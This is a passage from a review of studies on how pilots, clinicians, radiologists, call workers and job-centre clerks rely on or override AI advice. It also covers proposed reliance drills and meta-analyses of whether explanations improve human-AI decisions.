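Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested pilots more directly in *Beyond Recommendations*. In an Airbus A320 simulator, 32 professional pilots had to choose an airport after an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack and the closure of their destination. Each pilot used one of four versions of a tablet assistant, with eight pilots per version.

The basic version had no AI and listed nearby airports with their weather, runways and other facts. A second version recommended up to three airports once the emergency had begun, and used colours to show where an airport failed or barely met a criterion. A third gave "continuous support" by highlighting possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight, but never recommended one. This was meant to help pilots reason forward from the situation instead of backward from a recommendation. The last version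 gave continuous support during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The important test was a flight from Egypt to Hamburg. About an hour before landing, a power cut closed Hamburg airport, and the AI recommended nearby Hanover. This looked reasonable, but many other Hamburg-bound flights would also be heading there. In the real incident on which Zhang and colleagues based the scenario, Hanover had filled up. The AI didn't account for traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information in its table.

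| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Ruled out Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| **Recommendations** | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| **Continuous support** | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| **Both** | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Six of the eight pilots given AI recommendations made the mistake, compared with one of the eight without AI (p = 0.02). The pilots given recommendations knew the system's limits, could see the reasons for its advice on the screen, and were under no time pressure. The other two in that group, who thought of the traffic, had ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options.

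The increases with the other two AI versions could be due to chance. The pilots without AI also look less exceptional in the right-hand column, because two of them avoided Hanover for reasons unrelated to traffic and so made the right choice without spotting the problem. Pilots with both kinds of support thought of the traffic as often as pilots with no AI. With only eight pilots in each group, the difference between five and two could also easily be due to chance.

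The coloured highlights pushed pilots towards the wrong airport, even though the highlights were accurate about the runways. They marked slightly wet runways in red at some airports, including Berlin, which was a good alternative to Hanover. Pilots without the highlights dismissed the wetness as a concern or didn't mention it. Many pilots with the highlights also judged the runways safe but found the red hard to ignore. One said that red "doesn't look so good" and that this was partly why he had considered Hanover.

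Only one of the three scenarios really tested overreliance. The researchers had expected pilots to disagree with the AI in the heart attack scenario, where it recommended Casablanca over airports in Europe. But 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca because it was closer, including seven of the eight without AI. After the engine failure, almost everyone chose the same airport in Paris, which was the AI's top recommendation and a good one. Pilots made that decision faster with all three AI versions, by 85 to 119 seconds on average.

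In interviews, pilots asked questions that standard explanation methods don't answer. Seventeen wanted to know exactly what the system had taken into account, for example whether the time to an airport included the approach. Only a few asked how it weighted its criteria. Some suggested hiding the recommendation until the pilot had decided, which is a form of cognitive forcing. One compared this to the cockpit habit of letting the first officer speak first, because a first officer who has heard the captain's preferred airport is likely to agree.

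### Clinicians and a biased model

The largest of these experiments tested explanations on clinicians. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. The clinicians read short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They then judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

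Without AI, the clinicians' judgements were 73.0 per cent accurate. They then saw six cases with AI predictions. For three of these, the researchers deliberately used a systematically biased model. About half of the clinicians also saw an image-based explanation of each prediction.

| Change in accuracy from 73.0% | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
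| **Biased model** | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model reduced accuracy much more than the standard model improved it. Its explanations revealed the problem by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who noticed that the model was using bone density to diagnose a lung disease had good reason to ignore it, which would on average have restored accuracy to about 73 per cent. But explanations recovered only about two of the 11 percentage points lost, and even that gain could be due to chance.

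The explanations may still have helped. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their effect runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, and an effect at the upper end would have undone more than half of the harm. There is also no sign that they made clinicians more gullible, as explanations did in several lay experiments. But the interval rules out a full reversal of the harm, which a hospital would want if it relied on explanations to protect patients from a biased model.

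Many of the clinicians may not have known what to look for. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67 per cent were unaware that AI models could be systematically biased. A clinician who assumes the model has learned something useful could take a highlighted bone as a clue that doctors had overlooked. The researchers suggested clinicians might need more training with such explanations and that text might work better than images.

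### Radiologists and written reasons

Text did appear to work better in a later experiment, but not because it helped doctors catch more errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, an older model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

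| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis only** | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| **Ranked list of five** | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| **Step-by-step reasoning** | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation that came with the diagnosis was correct. For the ranked list, GPT-4's accuracy and the rates of following its advice refer to the top diagnosis.

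Only step-by-step reasoning significantly improved accuracy over no AI, though GPT-4 alone was still more accurate than any group of radiologists. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right. That fairly describes its advantage over the ranked list, but not over the bare diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or no reasoning. They improved mainly by accepting more correct diagnoses, as the students did with the unmanned vehicles.

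GPT-4 also performed differently in each format. It got one more case right out of 20 when it gave step-by-step reasoning than when it gave only a diagnosis. That could account for up to about 4.5 of the 7.2 points between those two groups of radiologists. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, radiologists who saw the reasoning still did better. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant.

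Radiologists who saw the ranked list followed GPT-4's wrong first choice at least twice as often as those in the other groups. This result is more surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. Another possible reason is that GPT-4 made seven errors in this format instead of four or five, and the additional errors may have been more tempting.

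This result isn't direct evidence against evaluative AI, which doesn't recommend any of its options. The first entry in a ranked list is still a recommendation, and the other four may just make it look more thorough.

### Why the simulator and clinical results differ

Part of the difference comes from what researchers measured. The simulator studies often reported overall performance, whereas Jabbour and colleagues isolated cases where the AI was biased. With a similar breakdown in the 2024 experiment on unmanned vehicles, much of the difference disappeared. Step-by-step reasons would also have seemed to work in radiology if Spitzer and colleagues had reported only overall accuracy.

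The explanations also differed. In the vehicle simulations, the agent's explanations used the same factors that operators used to make the decision, such as speed and coverage. The controllers saw a distance in nautical miles, which they work with every day. The clinicians saw which parts of an X-ray had affected a model's output. Radiologists don't normally diagnose pneumonia by considering which pixels mattered, so using this information takes an extra step that medical training doesn't teach.

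Operators also need something to check the advice against. Participants in Mercado and colleagues' study had just read messages containing the information they needed, and the controllers could compare the advice with their own preferred distance. In the Hanover scenario, the missing fact was not on the screen, so pilots had to think of it themselves. The clinicians could see that the biased model was relying on the wrong area, but they still had to diagnose a difficult patient. They also couldn't examine the patient or ask questions, as Hart could at the bedside, so the experiment may underestimate what clinicians would notice on a ward.

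Expertise gave limited protection against overreliance. Spitzer and colleagues found broadly similar effects among more and less experienced radiologists, and specialists benefited from step-by-step reasoning even on cases in their own field. The pilots knew that a closed airport sends traffic elsewhere, since five of the eight without AI mentioned it, but most didn't use that knowledge when they were given a recommendation. Experiments with laypeople therefore may not underestimate the benefit of explanations as much as their critics suppose, because operators who know enough to spot an error won't necessarily look for it.

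Training could still help, but these experiments can't show how much because none randomly assigned professionals to receive it. The students in the 2024 experiment watched a 20-minute presentation, practised 20 missions without advice, and then learned how to read each display. They also found out after every mission whether the system had been right. Even so, the detailed display didn't help them reject more wrong advice. The pilots' training went much deeper. Many airlines teach a decision procedure in which pilots list the facts and options, weigh the risks, and pause before deciding. In the one scenario that tested this procedure, it didn't prevent overreliance on a plausible recommendation.

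Lack of time doesn't explain the failures either. The radiologists could take as long as they liked, and the pilots in the Hanover scenario took about the same time to decide whichever version they had. When advice arrives may matter more than how long people have to consider it. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when given before the doctors had formed a first idea, but made little difference afterwards. This is a problem for cognitive forcing, which deliberately delays the advice, because doctors who have already settled on a diagnosis are harder to correct as well as harder to mislead.

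## Observation of deployed systems

Experiments with professionals leave out much of the job, such as the backlog, the manager and the consequences of a mistake. Researchers who study systems in daily use can see how these affect operators, but they usually don't know which advice was wrong. In a rare exception, a software fault at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania let researchers identify wrong advice.

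### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

Call workers in Allegheny County decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from records such as past welfare cases and criminal history. The score predicts how likely it is that someone will report the family again or that the county will remove a child from the home. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the screen labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", though a worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

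Database errors had replaced some of the tool's inputs with zeros, so workers saw some wrong scores, though most were close to the correct ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared workers' decisions with the scores they should have seen. The data ran from January 2015, before the tool's launch, to December 2017. The analysis covered 11,802 referrals in which the worker had a real choice.

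| What the worker saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| **"Mandatory" label, all cases** | 66% |
| **"Mandatory" label shown in error** | 57% |
| **Score of 11–15 that was too low** | Almost 60% |
| **Score of 11–15 that was correct or too high** | About 30% |

Workers overrode the label in 34 per cent of all cases and in 43 per cent of the cases where the label was wrong. They also investigated families with falsely low scores about twice as often as other families in the same score range. The tool displayed a score with no explanation, so workers did this without a dedicated tool for questioning it.

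Many of the decisions to investigate despite a low score seem to have been right. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether to open a case. Among the investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was lower than it should have been, but for only 15 per cent of the others. The study can't show whether workers were right to override high scores, because nobody visits a family that the hotline has screened out.

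A "wrong" score here means one that was miscalculated, not necessarily a wrong estimate of the child's danger. A family whose correct score was 15 might still have needed a visit because of what the caller had said, so the 57 per cent is not a rate of overreliance.

Workers were also better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct ones. Perhaps they found an unnecessary visit easier to justify than a missed case of abuse.

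Among families that should have had the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58 per cent before the launch to 71 per cent afterwards. The rise is hard to explain, because workers investigated these families about equally often whether the displayed score was correct or far too low, and the label can't have caused the rise in cases where it never appeared. Workers may have started to read the records more carefully once the tool arrived, or there may have been too few badly underestimated cases to detect a difference.

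De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers caught errors because they could still open the original records, had time to do so, and had learned the job before the tool existed. The correct family history was on another screen, so checking it took little effort. Workers hired after the launch might catch fewer errors.

They are unsure whether an explanation would have helped. A list of inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or workers might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records. The second is realistic, because people in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment read less of the evidence when they also saw written reasons.

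### Radiologists who checked and radiologists who didn't

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital for ten months, starting in January 2019. They watched the radiologists make more than 1,000 diagnoses in three departments, each with its own AI tool. None of the tools explained its results. Radiologists looked at the AI's answer only after reaching their own, which is a form of cognitive forcing, and the two answers differed in most cases.

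Chest radiologists used AI to look for possible lung cancers on CT scans. When the AI marked a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, scrolled through neighbouring images, changed the contrast and looked at older scans. Lebovitz and colleagues call these habits "AI interrogation practices". One radiologist, Dr. T, checked three marks this way, then added two to his diagnosis and rejected the third. The radiologists valued the tool because it sometimes found what they had missed. When it failed to load one afternoon, a radiologist messaged and then phoned a technician before reluctantly writing her report without it.

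Breast radiologists had less patience with their tool, which flagged many harmless spots. One described it as "just another step for me to do". They each assessed more than 100 patients a day and spent under three minutes on an average case. Most glanced at the AI's extra marks and dismissed them.

Paediatric radiologists estimated the maturity of children's bones by comparing a hand X-ray with textbook pictures, one for each year of age. The AI gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", which was more precise than the textbook allowed. When they disagreed with it, they looked again at the X-ray and the pictures, found nothing new, and usually kept their first answer.

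Lebovitz and colleagues don't report an override rate, and they couldn't determine whether the radiologists or the AI were right because the hospital lacked full information about patients' later health. In one case, a breast radiologist ordered more images of a spot that the AI had not marked. A colleague who saw the new images judged the spot benign. If that judgement was correct, following the AI might have spared the patient a second appointment.

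The study describes radiologists outside the chest department as accepting or ignoring the AI without much thought, but nearly all of its examples show them ignoring it. If the AI was often right, the main problem in those departments was underreliance. The chest radiologists' habits don't prove that they made good decisions, because a radiologist can examine a false mark carefully and still accept it.

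The bone-age tool's developers could have produced maps showing which parts of the X-ray mattered most, but the hospital had not installed this feature. The maps would have shown radiologists which bones the AI was looking at, which they kept asking about, but would not have given them a second X-ray or a more precise textbook. The chest radiologists questioned their AI without any explanation because the scans gave them plenty to examine.

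### Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups. Each person's group determined the help they could apply for. The system used fixed rules, not machine learning. The software took eight facts from a person's record, and a clerk selected standard answers to 16 more questions during an interview. A hidden formula converted the answers into points and recommended a group. In practice, people in the third group, who faced the most serious difficulties, could get very little help.

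According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur's *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (2025), clerks made the final choice but changed the recommended group in fewer than 4 per cent of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article about the system's abolition, gives an early figure of just under 1 per cent.

Clerks tended to accept the system's recommendations even though, in an official evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called it useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The procedure also made agreement easier, because clerks had to justify their choice only if they rejected the recommendation.

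Some clerks disagreed with the system in ways the override rate didn't capture. During the interview, they could select answers that led the system to recommend the group they wanted, and the statistics then recorded an accepted recommendation. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), a study based on interviews, documents and statistics, found both these hidden workarounds and a real reluctance to override.

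It is unclear how many of the official overrides were right, because the system had no clear standard for a correct recommendation. Under the law, help was supposed to suit a person's needs. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry had adjusted the formula to put about 60 per cent of people in the middle group and 20 per cent in each of the others. It later changed the targets to 70 and 15 per cent, and estimated that this would affect the classification of more than a tenth of unemployed people. Someone's group could therefore change even if their circumstances did not. Even with an accurate list of the points behind a recommendation, a clerk could not have learned from it whether the group suited the person.

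### When operators can afford to disagree

Polish clerks changed fewer than one recommendation in 25, even though they could change a person's group by giving a reason. Call workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to override the mandatory label, yet they did so in a third of cases. Formal authority to disagree doesn't explain this difference. The systems are too different for a strict comparison, but what operators expect to happen after an override may matter more than the procedure for making one. A clerk who gives a reason leaves a record that someone can later hold against her, while a call worker shares responsibility with the supervisor who approves the override.

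Blame can also encourage operators to check AI advice. One chest radiologist said that doctors would keep looking closely at cases because they were still responsible, and asked, "How can you trust the machine that much?" The effect of blame probably depends on which mistakes an organisation punishes. If managers investigate only the overrides that go wrong, accepting the advice is safest, even for an operator who doubts it.

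Lack of time discouraged checking in Poland and in the breast imaging department. The chest radiologists were also under pressure, but they spent extra time on the AI's marks because they expected to learn something. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' cost-benefit model. Lebovitz and colleagues warn that managers who buy AI to save time may pressure staff to skip these checks.

The operators who questioned AI most successfully had other information to compare it with. Call workers had the caller's account and the family's records, and chest radiologists had detailed scans they could examine from many angles. The bone-age radiologists had only one X-ray and a book. Other information isn't always enough, since breast radiologists often had earlier images and medical records but seldom used them to reconsider a mark they had already dismissed.

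Radiologists in the hospital got poor feedback, and for clerks in the job centres feedback was perhaps impossible. A radiologist who dismisses a mark may never learn whether it was cancer, and a Polish clerk had no correct answer to check a decision against. Without feedback, operators can't easily learn which kinds of advice to doubt, or whether their overrides do more good than harm.

Experts may need help before explanations are useful to them. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, reviewed earlier research and found that experts often reject explanations as too technical or irrelevant to their task. Simkute also did fieldwork with scientists and the developers of their AI software. The resulting recommendations are mostly that organisations should provide training, support and regular contact with developers before they introduce explanations. The thesis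 is about whether experts adopt and understand AI, so it doesn't report how often they overrode the AI or how many errors they caught.

In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) divides the influences on Polish clerks' oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. A questioning tool changes only the technology. It might show a clerk that a recommendation is wrong, but it won't lengthen her appointments or make her supervisor more tolerant.

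### Why the tool's effect is hard to isolate

None of these studies shows how much an explanation or prompt would have changed operators' decisions, because none compared similar operators with and without one. Organisations also tend to introduce AI together with new procedures and training, so even a clear improvement after launch could have several causes.

Field evaluations of explanation features remained scarce in 2025 and 2026. Sporsem and colleagues' study of Norwegian clinicians comes close, but it examined clinicians' trust in the predictions, not whether they caught wrong ones. Another recent study used data from a randomised trial in a real work setting, but it tested a whole advising programme rather than an explanation feature.

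*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) used the first four years of data from a trial that began at Georgia State University in 2016. The university assigned 520 students to specially trained advisers, who used algorithmic alerts and regularly reviewed students' degree plans. Another 517 students had ordinary advisers. After six years, the first group's graduation rate was 7 per cent higher. Georgia State was the only one of the 11 institutions in the wider trial to find significant benefits. The university combined the alerts, the training and the extra attention, so the result doesn't show which of them helped.

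Schechtman and colleagues examined whether advisers used information that an algorithm lacked, using logs of 5,269 meetings in which advisers recorded actions such as telling a student to see an instructor. For each kind of action, they tested whether it was linked to students' later results after accounting for the data available to an algorithm. Five kinds were, and by this measure about two-thirds of all recorded actions were "plausibly" based on advisers' own knowledge of the student. Advisers' notes support this by mentioning things like money problems and career plans.

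But the test can't prove that advisers chose well. An action that helped every student equally would also be linked to better results, even if advisers had picked students at random. Schechtman and colleagues prove more generally that observational data alone can't establish this kind of expertise. They also had no record of the risk predictions advisers saw, so they couldn't calculate an override rate.

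Even an accurate override rate wouldn't measure overreliance. Suppose operators override 4 per cent of a system's recommendations. If the system is wrong 4 per cent of the time and they override exactly those cases, they don't over-rely on it. If it is wrong 30 per cent of the time, they accept at least 26 of every 30 errors. They could also be rejecting only good advice. To distinguish these cases, researchers need a reliable way to identify the system's errors, which the studies of radiologists and job centres lacked.

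The rate also depends on what counts as an override. Polish clerks could avoid an override by changing an answer on the form. Call workers received a formal recommendation only for the highest scores, so a worker who investigated a family with a score of 3 would not have overridden one. A manager who sets a target for overrides would therefore learn little about overreliance and might encourage staff to reject good advice.

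### Reliance drills

An organisation that doesn't know which of an AI system's outputs are wrong can introduce errors deliberately. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exercises that secretly worsen an AI system's output to see whether operators notice, and compares them to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. The fault in Allegheny County accidentally had a similar effect, except that nobody was ready to step in when a worker accepted a wrong score.

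In a drill, the organisation decides what kind of mistake to plant, assesses the risks, runs the exercise, checks for harm, and then helps anyone who failed. The mistake has to be serious enough to matter but not too obvious. Hunter and colleagues show that a language model can write one. They told GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to give a convincing wrong answer to a medical exam question, and it attributed an unusual heart sound to the wrong heart defect.

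The main example is an AI assistant that drafts doctors' replies to patients' emails. In perhaps one draft in a thousand, the assistant would insert a small but important medical error. If the doctor tried to send the draft, the system would block it and tell the doctor about the mistake. Doctors could suspend these drills when a message was urgent. Doctors who repeatedly missed the errors might be given a training course, and failures across a department might lead to new safeguards or explanations of the AI's reasoning.

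The most serious objection is that a planted error could hurt someone if the block fails or the drill interrupts an emergency. Hunter and colleagues accept that some work, such as commanding nuclear weapons, is too dangerous for live drills. Organisations can use a training exercise instead, but operators who know they are in one may be more careful than usual. Drills could also make staff anxious about being tricked. Some might turn to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor, and others might start rejecting good advice. Hunter and colleagues recommend monitoring morale and discussing each drill with staff afterwards.

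The pass mark makes the last of these problems worse, because an operator who rejected everything would pass every drill. An organisation would also have to measure how often each person rejected correct advice.

Drills would give only a rough estimate of how often any one person catches errors. If a doctor reviewed 50 drafts a day and one in a thousand contained a planted error, ten drills would take 200 working days. Catching seven of the ten would be consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. Combining results across a department would give a better estimate, though planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the system's own.

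Drills could also test a questioning tool in live work if enough staff take part. A hospital could plant the same errors in the AI's advice to doctors who see explanations and doctors who don't, then compare how often each group rejects wrong advice and how often it rejects right advice.

Hunter and colleagues have proposed, but not run, a simpler trial in which about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would have no AI, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice with one or two planted errors and feedback on whether they caught the errors. The trial would show whether such a drill makes people more careful for the rest of the hour. A hospital would also need to know whether the effect lasts until the next drill, which might be weeks away.

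## Meta-analyses and systematic reviews

A meta-analysis converts each study's result into a common unit, usually the difference between two groups divided by how much individuals vary within each group. It then averages the converted results, giving more weight to more precise studies.

Most meta-analyses of AI advice measure effects in Hedges' g. If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a g of 0.1 means that one group is on average one point more accurate than the other, and a g of 0.5 means five points. The effects below are in g, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

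### What explanations add to the advice

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled nine articles in which people sorted cases into categories, for example by naming dog breeds or predicting whether defendants would reoffend. People who had an AI's predictions and explanations were more accurate than people working alone, with an effect of 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79). The predictions alone could account for all of this improvement. Only 11 comparisons, with 999 observations, included a group that saw predictions without explanations. In these, adding explanations had an effect of 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30), which could be due to chance.

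Schemmer and colleagues also estimated that the true effect in another study might fall between −0.59 and 0.74, so explanations could do substantial good or harm depending on the setting.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covers 27 articles containing 33 studies. AI advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations (0.28 to 0.76) compared with no support. Compared with AI advice alone, explanations added 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16), based on 7,706 participants. If accuracy has a standard deviation of ten points, that is a gain of less than one point. An earlier version, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), covered 14 papers and found the same effect of 0.09, but with a wider interval that just included zero (−0.01 to 0.18).

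Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials. Explanations had an effect of 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15). Common flaws were giving too little information about how people were assigned to groups and removing participants after assignment, which can leave the groups unequal if one loses more careless people than the other.

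The 0.28 is uncertain because only four of the 33 studies were high-risk, but the 2024 version showed a similar jump. The ratings are also lenient in one respect, because Haag still rated a study as low-risk if its only fault was that the researchers had not published their plans in advance.

The type of explanation made no clear difference. Feature attributions had the smallest effect in 2024 (0.06, against 0.17 for counterfactuals and 0.18 for examples) but the largest in 2026 (0.11, against 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals). A ranking that changes this much when new studies are added is probably noise, and designers have little reason to use it to choose between the three.

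The two teams also classified confidence scores differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted them as explanations. They therefore left Bansal and colleagues' experiments out of the comparison with unexplained AI advice, because everyone in those experiments who received advice saw at least a score. Haag counted a prediction with a confidence score as AI-only support. Confidence scores also help people question AI decisions, so some of Haag's comparisons test the effect of adding a second questioning tool.

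### People and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, asked whether people working with AI do better than either people or AI alone. They pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they did the same for generative AI, using 1,955 effects from 420 papers. For this second analysis, AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the numbers.

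| People with AI compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| **People alone** | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| **People or AI alone, whichever did better** | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In both analyses, people did better with AI than without it, but people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The result in the second row for 2026 is less certain than the paper's size suggests, because only 171 of its 1,955 effects came from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

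In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to either comparison. They suggest that researchers spend less effort on both and more on how to divide tasks between people and AI. This finding alone is weak support for that advice, because the experiments with and without explanations also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and those differences could hide a useful effect. Haag's comparison is better evidence because the groups with and without explanations came from the same experiments, and it also found very little difference between them.

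Whether the person or the AI was better at the task had a much stronger influence. People and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues. In one, people classified birds with 81 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 and the two together with 90. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 and the two together with 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, operators will be least able to question an AI on tasks where it outperforms them, which is also where an organisation has most reason to buy one.

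In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues call this result exploratory and didn't correct for the number of factors they tested. The result is also weak evidence that people questioned the AI more effectively. The AI was significantly better than people at decision tasks, so explanations would also have raised people's accuracy if they only led them to accept more of its advice.

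The automation adds some uncertainty. The researchers checked the agents' work on 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on a different company's model checked another 30. That agent agreed with 83 per cent of the decisions about which papers to include, and the disagreements arose when it couldn't open the full text. It found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

### Feedback and learning

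The nurse in the sepsis example might learn from experience that alerts driven by lactate are often false when the sample is old, but only if she finds out afterwards which patients had sepsis. Otherwise, she could read hundreds of explanations without learning which ones should make her doubt the alert.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 results. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice, and never told participants whether they had been right. Only ten of the 74 papers included such feedback.

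When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect of −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). When people had both explanations and feedback, the effect was 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

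This idea is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far. The positive estimate combines 24 effects, and its interval includes zero. According to the supplement to Berger and colleagues' paper, only four of the ten feedback studies tested explanations. No study randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues adjusted for a dozen such differences, one at a time, and the direction of the result didn't change, but four studies are too few for much adjustment.

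Two of the four studies fit the hypothesis poorly. In Bansal and colleagues' study, people and the AI together beat either alone on beer reviews, but they did just as well without explanations. Alufaisan and colleagues' study, in which participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, produced the worst result for explanations in Schemmer and colleagues' comparison with AI alone. The students who commanded unmanned vehicles in the 2024 transparency experiment also received feedback after every mission, and the detailed display still didn't help them reject more wrong advice.

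Feedback may also make people more accurate without teaching them to catch errors. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had decision-by-decision data, participants learned to side with an AI that was better than they were, provided they had useful information to learn from. They could do this just by accepting more of its advice.

Researchers could easily test the hypothesis by giving half of the participants feedback. If it is right, the tools will work worst in jobs like those of the radiologists and Polish clerks, who seldom or never learned whether a decision was correct. Berger and colleagues caution that late or unreliable feedback hinders learning.

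### What pooled accuracy can hide

Most of these meta-analyses pool accuracy or another measure of performance, and none pools overreliance. Accuracy can stay the same while overreliance rises or falls, so pooled accuracy can't show whether overreliance changed.

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice alone** | 72 | 12 | 80 |
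| **Explanation that prompts doubt** | 68 | 8 | 80 |
| **Explanation that reassures** | 76 | 16 | 80 |

Both explanations would count as having zero effect in a meta-analysis of accuracy, even though one cuts overreliance from 60 to 40 per cent and the other raises it to 80 per cent.

The problem gets worse as the AI improves. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, a one-point rise in the share of correct advice that people accept cancels out a four-point rise in the share of wrong advice they accept. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the same one-point rise cancels out a nine-point rise in the share of wrong advice accepted.

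Experiments have found that overreliance can fall or rise while overall accuracy barely changes. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, cognitive forcing clearly reduced overreliance. In Bansal and colleagues' beer review task, explanations made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

A small gain such as Haag's is equally hard to interpret. In a meta-analysis of accuracy, the explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* would count as a modest success, even though they didn't measurably help people override wrong advice.

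Counterfactual explanations may have a benefit that the average effect on accuracy doesn't show. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Lee and Chew in which counterfactual explanations reduced overreliance among both experts and laypeople. This is compatible with Haag's pooled effect of −0.02 on accuracy, because people may also have rejected more correct advice.

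Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that an organisation might reasonably add a person to a more accurate AI if that person prevents a few very serious errors, even though average accuracy would fall.

### Reviews that look at errors directly

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experimental studies of automation bias or overreliance, with 19,774 participants in total. It concludes that explanations are often not enough to reduce automation bias or improve accuracy. Explanations that were too technical, too demanding or too simple could even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. Romeo and Conti think getting people to verify the AI's advice themselves is more promising.

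An earlier review found that people over-relied more when checking a system was complicated. Designers therefore have to persuade operators to check more often while making each check easier. A screen that only makes checking more effortful may not help with either.

Romeo and Conti didn't calculate a pooled effect, so their conclusion depends on how they weighed studies that disagreed. They also left out conference papers, which excluded some of the best-known experiments, including Bansal and colleagues' and the apartment-price study. They searched reference lists and personal files as well as databases. Some of their 35 studies may have come from those lists and files, so another team could easily assemble a different set.

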